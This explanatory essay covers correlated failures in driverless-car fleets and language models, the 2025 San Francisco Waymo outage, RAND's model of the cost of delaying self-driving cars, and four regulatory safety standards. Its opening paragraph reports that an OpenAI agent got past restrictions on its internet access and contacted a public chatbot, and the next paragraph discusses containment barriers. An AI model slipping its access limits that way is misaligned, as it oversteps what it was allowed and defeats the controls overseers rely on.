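Developers have responded by restricting development as well as release. In September OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models after one agent got past the restrictions on its internet access and contacted a public chatbot. The company treated GPT-6.1 Astra as a separate matter and said the pause did not affect it, according to 24 Chasa's *OpenAI отмени пускането на новия си модел GPT-6.1 Astra*. OpenAI and Anthropic have also called for slower development of AI.

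A company that wants to keep an agent in the laboratory therefore needs good evidence that the laboratory can contain it. This is easier to get than evidence that the agent always does what people want, because engineers can specify which computers it may contact without specifying what it should do in every situation. But they also have to check the barrier for bugs. The agent that reached a chatbot in September got through a gap that OpenAI had missed.

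## From one passenger's choice to a rule for everyone

A passenger in a driverless taxi has little reason to care whether other cars running the same program fail on the same day as hers. A city that licenses thousands of these cars has to care, because many small failures can add up to a large one if they happen together. A choice that is rational for every passenger can therefore be a bad policy. Conversely, a very careful driver may be right to keep driving herself, even in a country where fewer people would die if most drivers switched to driverless cars.

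### When many copies fail on the same day

Suppose a city has 4,000 driverless cars, each with a 0.001 chance of breaking down on a given day. With *N* cars and a failure probability *q*, the expected number of breakdowns is *Nq*, or four a day. This holds even if the failures are correlated, because the expected total is the sum of each car's probability of breaking down.

The spread around the average is different. Each car contributes a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). If the failures of any two cars have a correlation of *r*, each car also contributes *rq*(1 − *q*) for every other car in the fleet. The variance of the total is therefore

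*Nq*(1 − *q*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*]

and the standard deviation is its square root. If *r* is 0, the cars fail independently. If *r* is 1, either all of them fail or none do.

| Correlation *r* | Expected breakdowns a day | Standard deviation | Expected square of the number of breakdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.0 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 4 | 4.5 | 36 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 12.8 | 180 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 40 | 1,618 |

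Even a correlation of 0.1 has a large effect, because the formula multiplies it by 3,999. For example, a fleet has this correlation if about 400 of its cars break down on one day in 100 and none do on the other 99. The passenger's own risk is still one in 1,000. But if the city can tow 20 cars a day, this fleet will leave about 380 cars in the street three or four times a year, whereas a fleet whose cars break down independently will practically never have more breakdowns than the city can tow.

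If every breakdown did the same amount of harm, the city could ignore the correlation. The last column of the table shows the harm if it grows with the square of the number of stopped cars, as it might if each stopped car also delays the tow trucks sent for the others. The correlated fleet then does about 80 times as much harm as the independent one, though it doesn't have more breakdowns. But a city that cared only about how many days had any breakdowns would prefer the correlated fleet, because the independent one has at least one breakdown on 98% of days.

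Human drivers also make mistakes at the same time, for instance on the first icy morning of winter. But they don't all start making the same new mistake overnight, as cars can when they receive the same software update.

### Separately written programs with the same mistakes

The obvious precaution is to use several different programs. Engineers have long had a version of this for critical software, called N-version programming. Separate teams write programs to the same specification, and a computer takes the majority answer. If three programs each fail independently on one input in 1,000, at least two will fail together on only about three inputs in a million.

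*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple missile-defence task, in which each program had to decide from radar points whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the task with one another. Every program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 ran on the same million inputs. Of these, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, but two or more programs failed on the same input 1,255 times, whereas independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

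Programmers working separately made mistakes in the same places because some parts of the problem were harder than others, not because they were careless. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with a computer's limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a line with the reference point in the middle. Knight and Leveson warned that their result might not extend to other tasks. They also said it showed that N-version programming was less reliable than the theory promised, but not that it was useless.

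Forty years later, *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the first 200 tests. In the million-input run, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected. Many programs made the same geometry mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they calculated the circle that passes through all three. But if the points are nearly in a line, a much smaller circle will cover them.

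Voting still helped. A single program failed on 387 inputs on average, and a group of three on 131. This comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of voting, because one program was responsible for more than half of all the failures. Without it, the average for a single program would have been about 173. Voting can overrule one bad program, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the programs in the group make.

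Shared failures matter most where the required reliability is highest. Suppose that two programs each fail once in 100,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. If just 1% of each program's failures are shared, both will fail together about once in ten million hours, a thousand times as often. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that no experiment can justify assuming independence at such levels of reliability, so adding a second program does not avoid the impossibly long tests they had calculated for one.

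### Language models that agree when they are wrong

Language models from different companies also share many of their mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined 71 models' answers to four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had picked wrong answers at random. Some agreement is natural, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. But more accurate models agreed more, even when they came from different companies, so models may not become more varied as they improve.

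In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the best of 15 models answered 90.5% of the questions correctly. A majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Fifteen models that were each right just 75% of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote if their errors were independent.

Forecasts give a similar result. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, so a user gains little by averaging them. By the variance formula, three equally good forecasters are worth 3/(1 + 2*r*) independent ones, which is about 1.2 for these models. The study gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical of human forecasters, and at 0.2 three people would be worth about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human figure comes from earlier research on other questions.

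Buying from different suppliers does not reliably prevent shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) tested leading models as judges of other models' answers. On one set of questions, the errors of judges from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among judges from Google's Gemini family. An average correlation can also understate how often every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) found that all 15 of its leading models were wrong on 16 of 480 questions, far more often than their pairwise correlations would suggest. Likewise, a city that knew the correlation between its taxis' errors would know the variance but not how bad the worst day could be.

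The same problem arises in hiring. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interview the quarter of applicants their model ranks highest. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview anywhere (0.75²⁰). When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these people were presumably poor candidates whom careful human recruiters would also reject, so 0.3% is not a fair target. But a good applicant whom the models misjudge is much worse off than one misjudged by a single recruiter, even if each firm chose the most accurate model it could find.

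### San Francisco without traffic lights

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut off power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars are programmed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes a car sends a request to a person in a remote centre to confirm that it may go, and waits for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. The program could therefore handle dark junctions, but the requests for confirmation came faster than people could answer them.

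In a filing with California's utilities commission, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they recorded 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. The trouble began at about 5 p.m., and the company suspended the service at about 5:55. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says that over 1,500 cars stalled, but it seems to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

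The passengers were mostly just inconvenienced, but other people were worse off. SFCTA reports that Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them at the substation. At least 63 times, somebody had to move a car by hand. The city's dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* describes one wait of 53 minutes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that hundreds of frozen cars could put lives at risk after an earthquake.

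This could have happened even if no car was defective. Suppose 20 remote staff each answer one request a minute, or 1,200 an hour in total. At 1,000 requests an hour, hardly any car waits long. At 1,500, the backlog grows by 300 an hour, and a car that requests help at the end of the first hour waits 15 minutes. Waiting cars then hold up traffic, which creates more situations in which cars need help. These numbers are invented; SFCTA says Waymo declined to tell the city how many remote staff it has for each car.

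Chow's rule for handing over difficult cases compares the risk of a mistake with the burden of asking for help. For one car on an ordinary day, asking takes a few seconds. During the power cut, the wait depended on how many other cars were asking, which the rule leaves out. It was sensible for each car to ask, but not for all of them to ask at once. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on internet law, describes a similar problem with clearing the streets. Some taxis were blocking others, and a system that treats each car separately may not identify which one has to move first.

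### One repair for every car

The connection that lets a company's cars fail together also lets the company send them all a correction at once, which nobody can do for every human driver in a city. Waymo told the commission that it now gets an alert when its cars' requests for help with dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and that it can mark a whole region as having no power. ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026) quotes Chinmay Jain, a director at the company, as saying that the cars then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance".

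A company can also find a bug in its fleet sooner than a person can find a weakness in her own driving. Suppose a bug causes one crash per million miles. At the weekly mileage they had reached in the spring of 2026, Waymo's cars would have about four such crashes a week, and the company could look for a common cause. A person with the same weakness who drives 12,500 miles a year would crash because of it once in 80 years, and would probably never learn that she had it.

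But an update can spread a bug as quickly as a repair. Waymo's trouble with school buses began with a new software release. A company can reduce this risk by installing each release in 40 of its 4,000 cars and watching them for a while before updating the rest. This would catch many ordinary bugs, but it wouldn't have revealed the problem in San Francisco, which required both a power cut and a large number of cars. To find such problems, a company has to rehearse emergencies. A regulator can also refuse to let the fleet grow until the company has enough staff to respond when cars need help and move them out of the way. Neither precaution would interest passengers much, so a company competing for them may neglect both unless the city insists.

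### What it costs to wait

Precautions take time, and if a program is safer than people, some of those who die in the meantime would have lived without the delay. In 2017 the RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves tried to estimate how many, in a report called "The Enemy of Good". Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, document the model they used. Its core can be put in one line. If people drive *M* miles in a year, self-driving cars cover a share *s* of them, and the death rates per mile are *h* for human drivers and *a* for the program, then the program saves

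*Ms*(*h* − *a*)

lives that year. The researchers added up the years under 500 sets of assumptions about how fast the cars improve, how fast people adopt them and how much people drive. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) sets out two of these futures:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
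| Later improvement | About 90% better by 2035 | Little left to make |
| Time until the cars cover 80% of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

According to the report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the early policy saved more lives in the long run under every set of assumptions, and in the short run under nearly every one.

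It isn't surprising that starting sooner saves lives if every car is safer than the driver it replaces from the first day and early cars don't hold back later ones. The size of the effect is more surprising, and it comes mainly from the later years. At today's US death rate and mileage (about 3.3 trillion miles a year), cars that are 10% safer and cover a tenth of the miles would save about 360 lives a year, while cars that are 90% safer and cover 80% of the miles would save about 26,000. The model therefore gives a reason not to reach the second situation 20 years later, but much less reason to oppose a six-month delay to repair a known bug.

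Kalra and Groves assumed that cars would improve faster if many people used them, because the programs would learn from more miles. That assumption now looks doubtful, because Waymo reached its present safety record with a few thousand cars and did not have to sell a barely adequate program to millions of people first. But it did need public roads and passengers, so a rule that kept every driverless car off the street until it was nearly perfect would also have prevented Waymo from reaching that record.

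A second difficulty is that nobody could have applied the early policy as stated. By a formula Kalra and Paddock had presented a year earlier, a test that could reliably distinguish a program that is 10% safer than people from one that is no safer would take about 50 billion miles of driving. A regulator who tries to admit programs that are 10% safer will therefore admit some that are worse than people. RAND's article acknowledges that there was no accepted method for finding out whether a car had reached a given threshold.

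The researchers themselves worried most about public anger. Kalra said that a backlash against a crash by even a relatively safe car "could grind the industry to a halt", and she thought the right moment was probably somewhere between the two policies. The figures in the table allow a rough calculation. If early introduction has a probability *b* of provoking a permanent ban before it has saved anyone, it saves (1 − *b*) × 1.1 million lives on average. That is more than 580,000 as long as *b* is below about 47%. The calculation assumes that late introduction carries no such risk, so it is if anything too kind to waiting. A ban would have to be both likely and lasting to justify a delay of 20 years. (RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was a co-founder of the self-driving company Nuro, and says that this had no influence on the report.)

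The model provides no way to decide how to weigh some people's lives against others'. Its logic would even support introducing a program slightly *worse* than people if this made later programs good enough sooner, although the people killed in the first years would not be the ones saved later.

### Four standards for a driving program

Regulators who accept that a program need not be perfect still have to say how good it must be. Issues in Science and Technology (2020) observed that there was no standard way to define safety for automated vehicles, or for transport in general. Several definitions are in use, and the same car can be safe by one and unsafe by another.

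The mildest rule is that a new system must be at least as good as what it replaces. French railway engineers have a well-known version, *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("at least as good overall"). The word "overall" allows a new system to be worse in some respects if it makes up for this in others.

In 2017 a German government ethics commission said that the authorities should license automated driving only if it promises to reduce harm compared with human driving, a condition it called a positive balance of risks. The comparison was with human driving as it is, including drunk drivers.

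British safety law uses a different kind of principle, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This means comparing the program with a safer version of itself. Suppose that a taxi covers 50,000 miles a year with a program that causes 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles, and that an extra sensor would prevent a fifth of those deaths. The sensor would save 0.00005 lives a year, worth about $710 if a life is valued at $14.2 million, the American government's figure. The company must fit the sensor unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, so it would have to pay $500 a year, and probably $1,000, but not $50,000. The other standards would not require the sensor at all, because the program is already much safer than people.

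The last standard compares the program with a good driver instead of an average one. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles designed to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and that roads are safer with the vehicles than without them. The Act became law in May 2024, but most of it depended on detailed rules that the government still had to write. In June 2025 ministers said they aimed to have the whole system working in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

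United Nations rules use almost the same driver. Regulation 157, which countries adopted in 2020 for systems that steer a car in its lane on motorways, requires the system not to cause any reasonably foreseeable and preventable collision. To make this testable, it describes a model driver who takes about three quarters of a second to start braking after recognising a danger. If she could have avoided hitting a car that cuts in, the system must avoid it too. In January 2026, a UN working party agreed draft rules for automated driving in general. These rely less on fixed tests, and ask manufacturers for a documented argument that the system is safe and for reports on how it performs in use.

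The choice of standard matters for a program in the middle. Drivers over the alcohol limit are involved in 30% of American road deaths but cover only a small share of the miles, so the rate for sober driving is very roughly 0.77 deaths per 100 million miles instead of 1.10. Take a program with a rate of 0.9:

| Standard | Compared with | Result for a rate of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| At least as good | 1.10, the average for human drivers | Pass |
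| Positive balance of risks | 1.10, or whatever driving it really replaces | Pass, if it doesn't mainly replace sober drivers |
| As low as reasonably practicable | The same program with every affordable improvement | Depends on what improvements are available |
| Careful and competent driver | 0.77 or lower | Fail |

The second result shows a weakness in using national averages. The program saves many lives if it carries people who would have driven home drunk, but it may lead to more deaths if it replaces only professional taxi drivers. A regulator would have to find out who the passengers are and how they would otherwise have travelled.

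### What people say they want

The public seems to want more than any of these standards requires. Peng Liu and colleagues (2019) asked roughly 500 people in China to accept or reject various levels of traffic risk from either human drivers or self-driving cars. People accepted less risk from the cars, and the researchers concluded that the public would tolerate self-driving cars only if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers.

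Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan (2021) ran three studies with 4,566 people to find the reasons. One was that people think they drive better than average, so a program that is only somewhat better than average seems to them worse than their own driving. The other was a general reluctance to rely on algorithms. Both proved hard to change, and the researchers suggested that advocates of self-driving cars might be wrong to emphasise safety so much.

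The best-known experiments on this reluctance are by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015). Participants had to forecast outcomes such as how well business students would do, and could earn money by betting on either a statistical model or a person. Those who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the person. They forgave human mistakes more readily than the model's.

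In 2018, however, the same three researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Jennifer Logg and colleagues (2019) found that ordinary people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, although professional forecasters gave it less. When Edmond Awad and colleagues described crashes in which a human driver and an automated car shared control and both made a mistake, people blamed the human more. So people are not hostile to machines in general, and their aversion is strongest after they have seen a machine fail.

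### Which of these demands are reasonable

Reacting strongly to a machine's mistake can be rational when little is known about the machine. The program that is equally likely to fail once in 1,000 uses or once in 20 is again an example. If it fails the first time anyone uses it, the chance that it is the less reliable kind rises from 50% to 98%. We learn less from a human driver's mistake, because we already have a good idea of how often drivers make mistakes. We also learn little from it about the driver of the next taxi, because two drivers differ in ways that two copies of a program don't.

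This excuse gets weaker as the evidence grows. One more crash hardly changes what we should believe about a program that has driven 270 million miles, unless the crash reveals a new kind of failure. The excuse also doesn't fit the forecasting experiments well, since many participants had seen for themselves that the model was better.

Many drivers can also reasonably want a program that is safer than the average driver. Most drivers may be safer than average, because a few dangerous ones can greatly raise the average risk. If nine drivers each have a risk of 1 and a tenth has a risk of 10, the average is 1.9, so nine of the ten are safer than average. A driver with half the average risk doubles her risk if she hands over to a program with average risk. She also gives up some control, because she can decide not to drive tired but can't make decisions for the program.

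Neither point applies to a taxi passenger, who isn't driving in any case, and neither justifies stopping other people from using the program. If a program twice as safe as human drivers could take over a tenth of American driving, a law that made everyone wait until it was five times as safe would lead to about 1,800 more deaths a year. A large margin is sensible while the estimate of the program's safety is poor, but a regulator should reduce it as the program drives more miles. The risk of many cars failing together doesn't justify the fivefold standard either, because a program that almost never crashes can still block junctions in a power cut. Limiting the size of the fleet would address that risk much more directly.

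The careful-driver standard seems the most defensible of the four for people outside the car. We already expect every driver to be careful and competent, and we punish those who aren't, so a pedestrian can fairly ask the same of a program. But the standard may be too strict as a condition for allowing any use, because a program that is safer than the average driver but less safe than a good one would still save lives if it mainly replaced drunk and exhausted drivers. A regulator could allow such a program late at night, when more drivers are drunk, and require it to be safer before it competes with sober professionals in the daytime.

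Individual choice is most likely to go wrong when a dangerous driver believes she is careful. She will keep driving herself when a program would be safer for her and for everyone she passes, and by her own estimate she is being rational. Her insurer has better information about her than she does, and can charge her more for driving herself.
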